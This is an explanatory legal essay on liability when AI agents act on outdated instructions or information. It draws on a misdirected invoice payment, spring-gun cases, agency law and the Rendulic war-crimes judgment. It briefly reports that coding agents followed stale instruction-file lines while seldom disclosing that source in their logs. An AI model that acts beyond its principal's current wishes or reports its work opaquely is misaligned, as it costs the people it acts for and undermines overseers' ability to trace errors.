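# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts on old instructions or outdated information

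## The gap between instruction and action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts in the world, for example by paying a bill, sending a message or deleting a file. A person sets the goal, limits and permissions, and the agent does the rest, sometimes within seconds and sometimes weeks later. If conditions change in the meantime but the agent carries on, and somebody loses money or gets hurt, a court has to decide whose conduct to examine, as of what moment, and based on what information. Judges faced versions of this problem long before AI, in cases about traps, employees and military orders, and they did not all solve it the same way.

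Suppose that on Monday the owner of a small business tells an AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice when it arrives. The business has the supplier's account number on file. On Wednesday the supplier emails the business to say that criminals have stolen its bank details, that it has changed its account, and that nobody should pay into the old one. On Thursday the invoice arrives and the agent pays into the old account. The money is gone, and the supplier still wants to be paid.

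Monday is the *instruction time*, when a person sets the agent's goal, limits and permissions. Thursday is the *action time*, when the agent takes the harmful action. The *interval* is the period between them, when the warning arrives. Judgment comes months later, when everyone knows that the old account was unsafe and Wednesday's email looks far more conspicuous than it did in a full inbox. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

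Businesses have begun to pay invoices in roughly this way. In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a live pilot in which AI agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' websites (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026). Consumer products give agents less freedom. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, released in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants, but a human must still approve each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval every time is only "a faster checkout button". People would then approve the instruction instead of each transaction, and nobody would decide at the moment of payment whether they want that particular payment.

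There are few figures on how often agents fail in this way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and their agents, puts 44 of 695 cases under "overextension of delegated authority", where a permission stays available after its original conditions have changed and nobody renews, narrows or revokes it. That category also covers permissions that gradually extend from one purpose to another, so probably only some of the 44 resemble the invoice case. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts from Reddit, counts 35 cases (0.5%) in which an agent failed to adapt as circumstances changed during a task, against 863 (13.0%) in which it broke an explicit instruction. Complaint counts are a poor guide to the underlying rate, because an owner whose supplier never changes banks has no loss to report, and an owner who does lose money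 this way may well describe it as fraud.

### Stale instructions and stale information

A *stale instruction* is one that the person who gave it would no longer give, because conditions have changed. If the owner had found on Wednesday that the goods were broken and decided to withhold payment, Thursday's payment would be a mistake even though the account number was still right. *Stale information* is a record or belief that was once true and is now false, and on which someone is still acting. In the original example, the owner still wants to pay the supplier on Thursday, but the account number is no longer correct.

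Whether an agent followed its instruction can depend on how the instruction is worded. If the agent sends a payment to a supplier's old account, the owner, who wants to avoid bearing the loss, will say the instruction was "pay the supplier", which the agent did not do. The firm that runs the agent will say the instruction was "pay the account on file", which the agent did exactly.

The distinction matters in law because of authority. The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and the agent's *actual authority* is what it may do, given what the principal has told it and what it may reasonably infer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, except that lawyers expect the specification to have gaps. Implied authority fills these gaps by allowing a human agent to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to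 need.

Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law by judges, practising lawyers and scholars, this happens when circumstances should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the principal revokes the authority, the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. So a human bookkeeper who had seen the broken goods might have lost the authority to pay for them before the owner said anything. A bookkeeper who had heard nothing would still have that authority, even if the owner had privately decided not to pay.

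An agent that acts on outdated information often still acts within its authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that a government department has authorised to refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If the agent makes a refund within that limit on a false premise, it still has actual authority to do so. By the same reasoning, the owner had authorised Thursday's payment, even though it was a mistake. A human bookkeeper who had read the supplier's email would not have had authority to make the payment. Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants, and no bookkeeper could have believed that the owner wanted to pay thieves.

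AI agents do act on outdated records, at least in software work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents with instruction files that contained an outdated line. The agents followed the stale path in two of the three cases, and the line did damage only where the task led the agent to what it described. The agents used the stale path in 133 runs but cited the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of them. An investigator reading the log would seldom have learned from the agent's own account where the error came from.

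### Whose decision is on trial

An AI agent cannot be a defendant. In the United States, an agent that moves money cannot bear legal responsibility for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, likewise assumes in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI has no legal personality. An AI agent also cannot owe its principal the loyalty and care that a human agent owes, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that someone else must owe these duties, for instance whoever deploys the agent.

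That leaves people and companies. The owner gave the instruction. Somebody in the business, perhaps the bookkeeper, should have read Wednesday's email. A software firm deployed the agent, connecting a model to the payment system and deciding whether the agent would check incoming mail before paying. A developer, often a different company, built the model. Wagman would add the merchant, the platform and the payment provider as parties who might bear a loss, and observes that there is no rule yet for deciding among them.

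Wagman favours deciding in advance that responsibility falls on whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. *Delegation Rights* (2026) develops a similar idea in more detail, placing responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The firm that provides the agent would answer for actions outside the agent's scope and for ignoring a revocation. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Thursday's payment fits none of these categories. It was within scope, nobody had revoked the instruction, and nobody had knowingly overridden the warning, which had not been read. The closest fit is the provider's responsibility for "unsafe automation under its control", but the owner and the firm would disagree about whether an agent that pays without checking the mail is unsafe.

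### Three possible rules

Under an *instruction-time rule*, a court judges the owner by the circumstances on Monday, when the account number was correct, the supplier was genuine, and asking for the payment was ordinary. The bookkeeper's conduct is irrelevant because the bookkeeper decided nothing on Monday. Military law has a similar approach in the Rendulic rule, under which a court judges a commander's decision on the information reasonably available when the commander made it. This approach protects people from being judged in hindsight, so they can know when they act what standard they have to meet.

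The rule does not automatically clear the owner, who could have anticipated on Monday what might go wrong by Thursday. Stolen and altered bank details are a common hazard of business. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from business email compromise, in which fraudsters trick firms into misdirecting payments, at $3 billion for 2025. An owner who gives an open-ended order to pay, with no provision for a change of account, may have been careless from the start. But the rule does not consider anything the owner did or neglected after Monday. It therefore treats an owner who kept checking the mail exactly like one who stopped, which becomes odder the longer the gap between instruction and payment.

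Under an *action-time rule*, the court considers whether it would have been reasonable for the owner to make this payment by hand on Thursday. The rationale is that nobody should escape a duty of care by handing the job to a machine. But the answer depends on what the court assumes the owner knew. An owner who had read Wednesday's email would not pay the old account, while one who had not read it would enter the same number as the agent did. The court therefore has to decide how attentive the imagined owner is. If it assumes the owner knew every fact that was available somewhere on Thursday, it holds the owner to knowledge that no real person had.

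Under an *interval rule*, the court looks at everything from Monday to Thursday, including any failure to update the agent or stop it. The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute for US states, offers a precedent for treating a stretch of time as a single piece of conduct, because it defines conduct so that it can include "a series of acts and omissions". But under the code, an omission without any action can make someone guilty only if the law defining the offence expressly says so or the person had a legal duty to act. For the invoice, the court would ask when the email came, whose job it was to read it, and how long that person then had to act. An email that arrived at nine on Wednesday morning would have given the business a day, but no sensible office routine would have caught one that arrived a minute before the payment. The court could also examine the software firm's role, for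 instance whether its product gave the owner a quick way to halt a payment or required *reauthorisation*, a fresh check that the agent still had permission to act.

On Wednesday, the business should have held the payment and phoned the supplier on a number it already had. Switching the account at once would have been rash, because an email announcing new bank details is a common way to start a fraud. In *Business Email Compromise*, the FBI advises verifying any change of account number with the person who asks for it. Under an interval rule, failing to pause can therefore be a fault even if no one knew by Wednesday evening which account was safe.

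This rule can require too much supervision. If the owner must watch the agent all week, the agent saves very little work, and an owner with forty suppliers cannot watch it at all. Much depends on how often a reasonable person would check the agent, and on whether the stakes justify checking more often.

### Knowing, being able to know, and having to find out

Under any of these rules, a court has to establish what somebody knew. A bookkeeper who opened the email on Wednesday knew about the stolen bank details. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. A bookkeeper who saw the subject line "stolen bank details" but didn't open the message may come close to meeting that standard.

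If the email sat unopened, the bookkeeper *could have known* what it said, but that means little on its own because a person with enough time could find out almost anything. The bookkeeper *should have found out* if a reasonable person in that job would have opened the email, which is probably true of a message in the accounts inbox but may not be true of one in the spam folder. A related idea, foreseeability, concerns whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected this kind of harm.

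In commercial law, a business can also have notice of something that nobody in it has read. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business transactions, as published by the New York State Senate, a person receives a notice once it is duly delivered to a place held out for such messages. For an organisation, the notice takes effect when it comes to the attention of the individual conducting the transaction, or when it would have done so had the organisation exercised due diligence, whichever is sooner. Due diligence means keeping "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information and generally following them. The drafters assumed that a human would conduct the transaction. On Thursday only the agent was conducting it, and it is hard to say when a warning would have come to the agent's attention.

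Giving the agent access to the inbox would not fully solve this. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that finding out what knowledge a system retains is an open scientific problem.

### Liability, guilt and blame

In a civil case the court decides who bears the loss, usually by ordering one party to compensate another. A defendant can sometimes be liable without being at fault. Under the Restatement, for example, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. In England and Wales, existing civil law already covers a good deal of AI harm. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that contract, negligence, product liability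 and other established doctrines apply to such harm. The developer is the party least exposed to liability. *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

Most serious criminal offences require a culpable state of mind. An agent might reopen a gas valve on Thursday, following Monday's schedule, while a repair crew is inside the pipe. A manager who knew about the repair and let the schedule run may be *reckless*, which in the Model Penal Code means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager who never read the repair notice did not consciously disregard the risk and can at most be *negligent*. Under the code, negligence requires that the failure to perceive the risk was a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, a harder test than civil courts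 ordinarily apply. Delegating to an agent makes conscious fault rarer. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes one of the Commission's own scenarios, in which a company lets an AI system write to investors and no human checks the messages. Some of the messages are false, but no employee knew it, so a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge could not do so.

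People can assign moral blame without a court. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), a law review article, quotes the legal scholar Susan Pilcher on the older meaning of a "guilty mind", which was that someone had consciously made a choice that others could justly hold against them. No person chose to make Thursday's payment, so the choices to examine are the owner's on Monday and what anyone chose to do or put off on Wednesday.

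Blame and liability can also fall on different people. Suppose a salesperson in the same business happened to see the supplier's warning, thought it looked serious, and told no one. Colleagues might fairly think less of the salesperson. Yet under the fuller wording in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007), due diligence did not require the salesperson to pass the warning on, unless doing so was part of the job or the salesperson had reason to know of the invoice and how much the warning affected it.

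## Spring guns and human agents: the older law of acting through others

Long before computers, landowners could set a device to act while they were away. A spring gun is a loaded firearm with a wire tied to its trigger, so that anyone who walks into the wire or opens a door fires it. The owner makes every decision when setting the gun, which may go off weeks later at whoever is there. An owner could also send a watchman or a land agent, who would check the situation before acting.

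When a spring gun maimed someone, English and American courts judged its owner by the actual facts at the moment it fired, even if nobody could have known them. For a human agent, the courts considered what the agent knew or should have known at the time, and interpreted the agent's instructions in that light.

### Two spring guns and their victims

In the 1820s a man named Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden in Gloucestershire, nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun, with wires running about fifteen inches above the ground across the paths and tulip beds. He put up no warning notice. When a peafowl strayed into the garden, a nineteen-year-old named Bird went in to fetch it. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, the gun wounded him severely above the knee.

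Bird sued, and the Court of Common Pleas found for him in *Bird v Holbrook* in May 1828. Mr Justice Burrough pointed out that if Holbrook had been there, he could not lawfully even have detained Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Chief Justice Best put more weight on the missing notice, which he took to show that Holbrook wanted to injure trespassers and not just keep them out (Bohlen and Burns, 1926, *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*).

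Notice mattered because of an earlier case, *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), in which a trespasser lost his claim because he knew there were spring guns in a wood, went in anyway and trod on a wire. One of the judges reasoned that a trespasser who knew about the guns had in effect fired the shot himself. The decision caused such an outcry that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or grievously injure, except inside a house at night. American courts never adopted *Ilott* in full. Bohlen and Burns thought its reasoning weak, since nobody gains the right to shoot a trespasser by announcing it beforehand.

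The best-known American case comes from Iowa. Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse that nobody lived in, and for about ten years intruders had broken its windows and taken things, despite boards and no-trespassing signs. On 11 June 1967 she and her husband Edward wired a 20-gauge shotgun to a bed so that opening the bedroom door would fire it. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. On 16 July Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and opened the bedroom door. The shot tore away much of his lower leg, and he spent 40 days in hospital.

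Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50, then sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), which Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts* reprints. The majority relied on the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that a landowner may use a man-killing device only against someone he could lawfully injure in the same way in person. It also quoted a comment to section 85 of the first Restatement of Torts that gives the same rule.

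Section 85 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts keeps this test. A person who sets a device likely to kill or seriously injure has a defence only if, when the device went off, the setter could lawfully have done the same harm to the intruder in person. The timing made no difference in *Katko*, because Katko was the kind of intruder the Brineys expected, and they had no right to shoot someone for stealing bottles either on 11 June, when they set the gun, or on 16 July, when it shot him. Timing matters more in *Bird*, where Holbrook set the gun for thieves but it shot someone who was fetching a bird.

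### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Suppose a householder's night watchman shoots a harmless neighbour, whom he reasonably mistakes for a violent burglar. According to Bohlen and Burns, the householder is not liable, because the law excuses the watchman's mistake. If a spring gun had shot the same neighbour, behaving in the same suspicious way, the householder would be liable.

Bohlen and Burns admit that this is puzzling at first, and take their explanation from *State v. Green*, a 1921 South Carolina case. An owner who shoots someone in person must show both that a reasonable person would have felt in danger and that he actually believed he was. This protects innocent visitors, because even in suspicious circumstances an owner who is present might realise that the visitor is harmless and hold fire. A spring gun removes that chance, so the owner who chose it bears the risk that the visitor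 is harmless.

This settles how much a court should assume an absent owner knew, which the action-time rule left open for the invoice. For spring guns, the owner's knowledge is irrelevant. In a 1923 Virginia case, a policeman tried the front door of a shoe repair shop and a gun attached to it killed him. The court upheld the shopkeeper's murder conviction, regardless of what he had expected when he set the gun.

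Bohlen and Burns saw a case for a gentler rule in occupied houses. A person who aims carefully at a murderous attacker is not liable if the bullet goes astray and hits a passer-by who appeared without warning. A householder who sets a gun only at hours when nobody but a burglar is likely to come has arguably been just as careful. Under the gentler rule, a court would ask what the householder could have foreseen when setting the gun, which makes it an instruction-time rule. But Bohlen and Burns found no decision, or even a passing judicial remark, that supported it, and expected courts to keep holding householders liable.

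Justice Larson, dissenting in *Katko*, also focused on what the Brineys intended when they set the gun. Both testified that they meant only to scare intruders, and Larson thought a properly instructed jury should decide whether that was true. If it was, he would have held them liable for negligence at most. The evidence did not favor them, since Edward Briney never explained why he had used a loaded shell and aimed the gun where it would hit somebody. Even Larson accepted liability regardless of intent where a gun guarded against mere trespassers, because a child might set it off.

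The test can also work in the setter's favour. In *State v. Moore*, a Connecticut case of 1863, a blacksmith whose shop had been burgled left loaded guns in it at night, and prosecutors charged him with endangering people on the road outside. Judge Butler wrote that setting the guns was not unlawful in itself. Breaking into a shop at night to steal counted as burglary in Connecticut, and the law allowed killing to prevent burglary, so the blacksmith could have justified a burglar's death. He escaped conviction because the jury had not found that shot could reach the road with enough force to hurt anyone. On this reasoning, an owner setting a gun could not know whether he would have a defence, because he might have a complete one if a burglar tripped it and none if a lost child did.

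Iowa later made it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that is meant for a person and can cause serious injury. Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), the offence is complete when someone sets the device, even if nobody ever comes near it.

### Fences, spikes and lesser harm

Barbed wire, like a spring gun, can injure a thief or a child, but the law treats it much more leniently. Bohlen and Burns found no English or American case that made an owner liable to a trespasser for injuries from barbed wire, a spiked railing or broken glass on top of a wall. An owner standing at the fence would seldom have had the right to cut a harmless trespasser's hands. These barriers would therefore be unlawful if Burrough's maxim, that no one may do indirectly what he may not do directly, were a general principle. Bohlen and Burns doubted that it was.

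They justified the exception on practical grounds. The injuries are usually slight, and nobody can patrol a long boundary all day. People can see the wire in daylight, and at night they know that such fences are common. If a device is one that nobody expects, the owner must take reasonable steps to warn people who are likely to trespass.

Even an innocent passer-by could lose his case. In *Kelly v. Bennett*, a Pennsylvania case of 1890, a man slipped on an icy pavement, put out his hand to break his fall and impaled it on a spiked railing. The court overturned the judgment he had won, because the owner had a right to guard the sunken area in front of his house and the spikes were useful for stopping boys from climbing over. But courts did hold owners liable for cattle injured by barbed wire strung so loosely that it was likely to entangle them. In both kinds of case, the judges examined how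 the owner had built the barrier and did not ask whether he would have been allowed to inflict the injury in person.

The American Law Institute's *Defense of Actor's Interest in Possession of Land and Personal Property*, a 2020 draft for the third Restatement of Torts, takes the same approach, with one section for people who defend property in person and another for mechanical devices. A person who uses force must reasonably believe that somebody is intruding, or about to, and that nothing milder will work. A device must be reasonably necessary, proportionate to what it protects, either customary or made known to likely intruders, and neither intended nor likely to cause serious bodily harm. The test for devices does not depend on what anyone believed about the particular intruder.

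An owner can check all of this before anyone arrives. For minor injuries, then, the law comes close to an instruction-time rule, and courts judge the owner by the facts at action time only when the device can kill or maim. *Bird* and *Katko* are therefore poor precedents for a misdirected payment, which physically injures nobody. They also concern people who set out to hurt or frighten intruders and claimed a right to do so. The business owner who asked for the supplier to be paid did not want anyone to suffer a loss, so a claim against that owner would more naturally rest on carelessness or on the unpaid debt.

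### Instructions to a human agent

A human agent must reconsider an instruction before carrying it out. Under section 33 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an agent may do only what they can reasonably infer the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated and what the agent knows or should know when acting. Section 2.02 of the third Restatement likewise bases actual authority on the agent's understanding "when the agent determines how to act", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*.

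This rule usually expands what an agent may do. In a Restatement illustration discussed in Open Casebook, Pat employs Anne as an auctioneer to sell goods. Pat never mentions accepting bids, but Anne may accept them because auctioneers normally sell that way. The rule can also narrow what an agent may do. Under Section 2.02, agents must read their instructions in context, including any circumstances they have notice of. An instruction that plainly covered a sale in January may no longer cover it in April, even if the wording is the same.

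The rule also protects the agent when a principal regrets a deal and complains that the agent should have known better. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes the standard for such complaints, under which an agent is liable only for going against the principal's instructions as someone with the facts available to the agent at the time would have understood them. Facts the agent learns later are therefore excluded.

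Under section 3.09 of the third Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that no sensible reading of the instruction fits them. This might have happened to the bookkeeper who had seen the broken goods. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent who has orders to buy silver when the price doubles overnight. The agent may reasonably infer that the order has lapsed, or only that it is on hold until the agent has spoken to the principal.

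None of these rules sets a minimum size for the change. A 2% rise in the price of silver would not normally cancel an order to buy it, but a doubling might. For changes in between, the agent has to judge how much the price mattered to this principal. A manufacturer who needs the silver to fill an order by Friday may want it at almost any price, while a speculator may not.

### Land with oil under it

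Suppose that in January a landowner asks an agent to sell a farm for $200,000, and tells a prospective buyer that the agent has authority to sell it. The landowner then goes travelling. In March a drilling company finds oil under the farm, which is now worth perhaps $2 million. In April the buyer offers $200,000.

An agent who has read about the oil should realise that the landowner would almost certainly not want to sell at the January price. The agent's actual authority to sell at that price has therefore ended, even though the landowner has said nothing and may not have heard the news. The agent should contact the landowner and wait. An agent who sells anyway may have to compensate the landowner.

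If the agent has not heard about the oil, and had no reason to, the agent still has authority to sell. The sale is within the agent's instructions as a reasonable agent would understand them, so the agent has done nothing wrong. Leaving aside the rules of contract law on mistakes, the landowner has sold a $2 million farm for $200,000. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the agent should have found out. Missing a front-page report in the local newspaper is harder to excuse than missing an unpublished survey.

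The buyer never saw the agent's private instructions and knows only that the landowner said in January that the agent could sell. That statement gives the agent *apparent authority*, a power to bind the principal that rests on what the principal has led the other party reasonably to believe. Under section 3.11 of the third Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends when the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority to act.

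So if the agent knew about the oil and sold anyway, a buyer who knew nothing about it could still hold the landowner to the deal. The landowner would have to recover the loss from the agent, who may not have $1.8 million. A buyer who had read about the oil and knew the landowner was travelling and out of reach would find it much harder to claim they reasonably believed the agent could still sell at the old price.

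This may look harsh on the landowner, who did nothing wrong in April, but the landowner chose the agent, vouched for the agent's authority, and could have told the buyer that any sale needed fresh confirmation. The buyer had no comparable way to learn what the landowner would now want. If every unseen change of circumstances could undo a contract, careful buyers would insist on speaking to the principal before each deal, and there would be little point in having an agent.

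### What each rule assumes

The rules for human agents work only if the agent can notice things. Section 2.02 depends on what the agent "reasonably understands", and section 3.09 on what the agent "should reasonably conclude". Agency law also assumes that, before the agent acts, the principal can send new instructions and an unsure agent can ask. So the law can leave much to the agent's judgment without requiring the principal to foresee every change when giving the instructions.

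The spring-gun rules, by contrast, assume an instrument that cannot exercise judgment. A gun cannot recognise a policeman or judge whether its owner would still want it to fire. As Bohlen and Burns observe, it also cannot give the warning that an owner would often have to give before using force, or choose a milder response. Setting it carefully does not change that, so courts asked who had put the gun there and whether that person could lawfully have shot this particular visitor.

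A land agent who has not heard about the oil will sell just as surely as a machine would. But under agency law, a court can ask whether the agent should have heard, and hold the agent responsible if so. A spring gun cannot be held responsible, so only its owner is liable for the result.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either group. An AI agent may be able to read a warning and still fail to act on it, and whether agency law suits such a system has been disputed in the 2020s. Bohlen and Burns had a smaller version of this problem with watchdogs, which they thought could recognise only the most frequent lawful visitors. Dogs also vary so much in size and ferocity that some belong with barbed wire and others with spring guns. Bohlen and Burns left dogs for a separate article.

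## The Rendulic judgment of 1948 and the law of war built on it

On 19 February 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of the wanton destruction of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province. His troops had burned it to slow a Soviet invasion that never came. The tribunal judged him on the facts as they had appeared to him, whereas a court trying the owner of a spring gun would have considered the facts as they were. Lawyers have since made the tribunal's approach a general rule for judging decisions in war.

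Rendulic gave his order in late October 1944, and German forces were still carrying it out months later, after one of the main threats that prompted it had faded. The case therefore has one instruction time and many later action times, although the tribunal treated it as a single decision.

### The burning of Finnmark

Finland fought alongside Germany until September 1944, when it made a separate peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops in the country fourteen days to leave. Rendulic's 20th Mountain Army could not leave that fast, because two of its three corps had to cover about 1,000 kilometres of very poor road to reach Norway. Their retreat took three months. In mid-October Rendulic also had to send his four best divisions back to Germany, which cut the army roughly in half.

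Soviet forces attacked Rendulic's troops in the far north of Finland on 7 October. They crossed into Norway on 18 October, reached the town of Kirkenes on 25 October, and took up defensive positions near the Tana River. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) gives these dates. In it, the lawyer Nobuo Hayashi sets out the findings of a book on the case that he edited with Carola Lingaas.

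On 28 October Hitler ordered Rendulic to devastate Finnmark and the neighbouring county of Troms. The next day Rendulic told his units to destroy all the houses and remove the inhabitants by force. His order included the remark "Pity for the civilian population is out of place", which the prosecution quoted in its closing speech (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 7*).

German and Soviet troops last fought each other in Norway in early November. By late November it was increasingly clear to Rendulic that the Soviets were unlikely to invade from the east, though he still faced other possible threats, including landings from the sea. The destruction went on, and on 19 December German boats landed parties at the fishing village of Gamvik to destroy it a second time, because about 300 people who had escaped the evacuation had built shelters from the wreckage. Rendulic left his command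 in January 1945, and according to the prosecution the destruction continued until Germany surrendered that May.

The Germans drove more than 40,000 people out of Finnmark. The tribunal saw no evidence that the evacuation had directly killed anyone, but later estimates put deaths from exposure and other causes at more than 300.

### The charge and the acquittal

The charge was based on article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The defence depended on that exception, because the tribunal held elsewhere in the same judgment that military necessity cannot excuse breaking a rule that makes no exception for it. A general could therefore plead necessity for burning villagers' houses but not for shooting innocent villagers.

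The prosecution argued that Rendulic knew there was no necessity for his order. It said that none of his troops had seen a Russian for more than a week when he gave it, and that the Soviets had too few men and too long a supply line to go further into Norway. It argued that he could have learned this from intercepted radio messages, prisoners, spies and reconnaissance flights. It also relied on the testimony of Ferdinand Jodl, one of Rendulic's corps commanders, who said the order was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign rather than carry it out again.

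Parts of the prosecution's argument were weak. Soviet troops had reached Kirkenes only four days before Rendulic's order, and the fighting continued for another week or so, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecution's claim that contact had already ended. The prosecutor was also partly guessing about the spies, saying only that it was "safe to assume" the Germans had left some behind. The Nuremberg Trials Project also holds testimony from a general who led a Norwegian brigade through Finnmark that winter. He said it had been clear from the beginning that the Russians would not come, but he was on the Allied side, and it may not have been clear to Rendulic.

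Rendulic blamed the Arctic winter for his limited information. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) quotes his testimony that by mid-November the nearest German airbase was about 1,000 kilometres from the Murmansk railway, whose traffic he needed to watch, and that there were only a few hours of daylight.

The judges largely accepted this. In the part of the judgment reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), they noted that excellent Soviet troops were pursuing the Germans, with two or three land routes open to them and ships available for landings behind the German lines. Gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in Finnmark, which suggested that the Germans had expected an attack. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the danger "did not actually exist". They declined to decide whether the destruction had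 been necessary and asked only whether Rendulic had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" given the conditions at the time. They concluded that he had, and that even if he was mistaken, he had committed no crime.

The tribunal still convicted Rendulic on the other three counts, which covered the killing of hostages in the Balkans, unlawful orders and the ill-treatment of civilians. It sentenced him to twenty years, and he served until 1951. Among the victims were Italian officers who had resisted when the Germans tried to disarm them after Italy changed sides. Shooting them was unlawful on any view, but the judges added that it happened after "the danger had passed" and could only have been revenge. The judges were evidently able to consider whether a danger had ended before the harm was done, but they did not do so for Finnmark.

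### Honest or reasonable

Later writers quote the key sentence of the acquittal as saying either that Rendulic could "honestly" conclude that military necessity justified his decision or that he could "reasonably" conclude it. Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute prints both versions. The judgment has "honestly" in both the United Nations War Crimes Commission's text and a second law report, *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)*, and neither report uses "reasonably" anywhere in the passage on Finnmark.

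Whether a court requires a belief to be reasonable or only honest can decide a case. For example, a commander may be sure that an enemy division is about to attack, and burn a village to deny it shelter, while a report on his desk shows that the division has gone home. He hasn't read the report because he thinks little of his intelligence officers. A court that asks only whether his belief was honest would acquit him, but one that also requires it to be reasonable would ask why he didn't read the report.

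A second commander reads all the reports, which would lead most officers to expect an attack. He privately doubts that one is coming, but burns the village because his superior wants it burned. He fails the test of honesty because he did not believe the burning was necessary, even though a reasonable officer could have believed it was.

The tribunal's test went beyond Rendulic's state of mind. The judges also found that the conditions, as he saw them, were "sufficient" for his conclusion, which implies that some conditions would not have been. But Hayashi points out that they never explained what made these conditions sufficient. He reads the judgment, along with several other trials after the Second World War, as testing both whether the belief was genuine and whether it was reasonable. That is a fair reading of the trials as a group, but the Finnmark passage alone gives it only modest support.

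### What Rendulic believed

The historians in Hayashi and Lingaas's book think Rendulic was closer to the second commander. He seems to have been convinced that his army needed to destroy some property, such as roads and military installations, but not that it needed to destroy everything or drive everyone out. He and his senior officers cared mainly about getting the army home and regarded the rest as a distraction.

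The plan for total destruction appears to have come from Josef Terboven, who ran occupied Norway for Hitler. His motive was largely political. If the Allies took the north, the Norwegian government-in-exile would return from London and threaten both Terboven's administration and the collaborator government of Vidkun Quisling. A province without people would be worth less to them. After failing to interest Rendulic in a voluntary evacuation, Terboven declared on 26 October that the Soviets would invade and that the area should be completely destroyed. Hitler agreed two days later.

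An officer from Rendulic's staff testified at the trial that they had decided on their own initiative not to carry out the full destruction, because winter was coming and they had considered the Norwegian population. The prosecutor replied that if there was room for such feelings, the destruction could not have been a military necessity. The officer answered, in the transcript kept by the Nuremberg Trials Project, that "not every military necessity has to be carried out." This answer is a problem for the defence, because the Hague Regulations allow only destruction that war imperatively demands, and war does not imperatively demand that an army burn houses it can choose to leave standing.

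If the historians are right, Rendulic should have lost on the test the tribunal applied, because he did not honestly believe that total destruction was necessary. They infer his beliefs from the documents he left, so their conclusion is only probable. The prosecution is partly to blame because it did not press him on his mixed motives or ask why he had not varied the destruction according to the threat in each place. The judges appear to have taken his account of the military situation at face value. They did not work out what he knew, or could reasonably have known, at different places and dates.

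*The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage* (Bones and Hatlehol, 2024) finds that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. The acquittal shocked the Norwegian public, because about 500 days earlier the main Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts.

Hayashi also considers cases where hindsight would help the commander. If the Soviets had invaded after all, the burned villages would have slowed them down, and Rendulic could have cited that result. A consistent rule would ignore this kind of hindsight too. If a commander burns a village for political reasons, the arrival of an unexpected enemy there a month later does not give him a better excuse.

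### An order that outlived its reason

On 29 October, Rendulic could plausibly have feared that the Soviets would keep advancing. A soldier who burned a farm in December was still acting on that October assessment.

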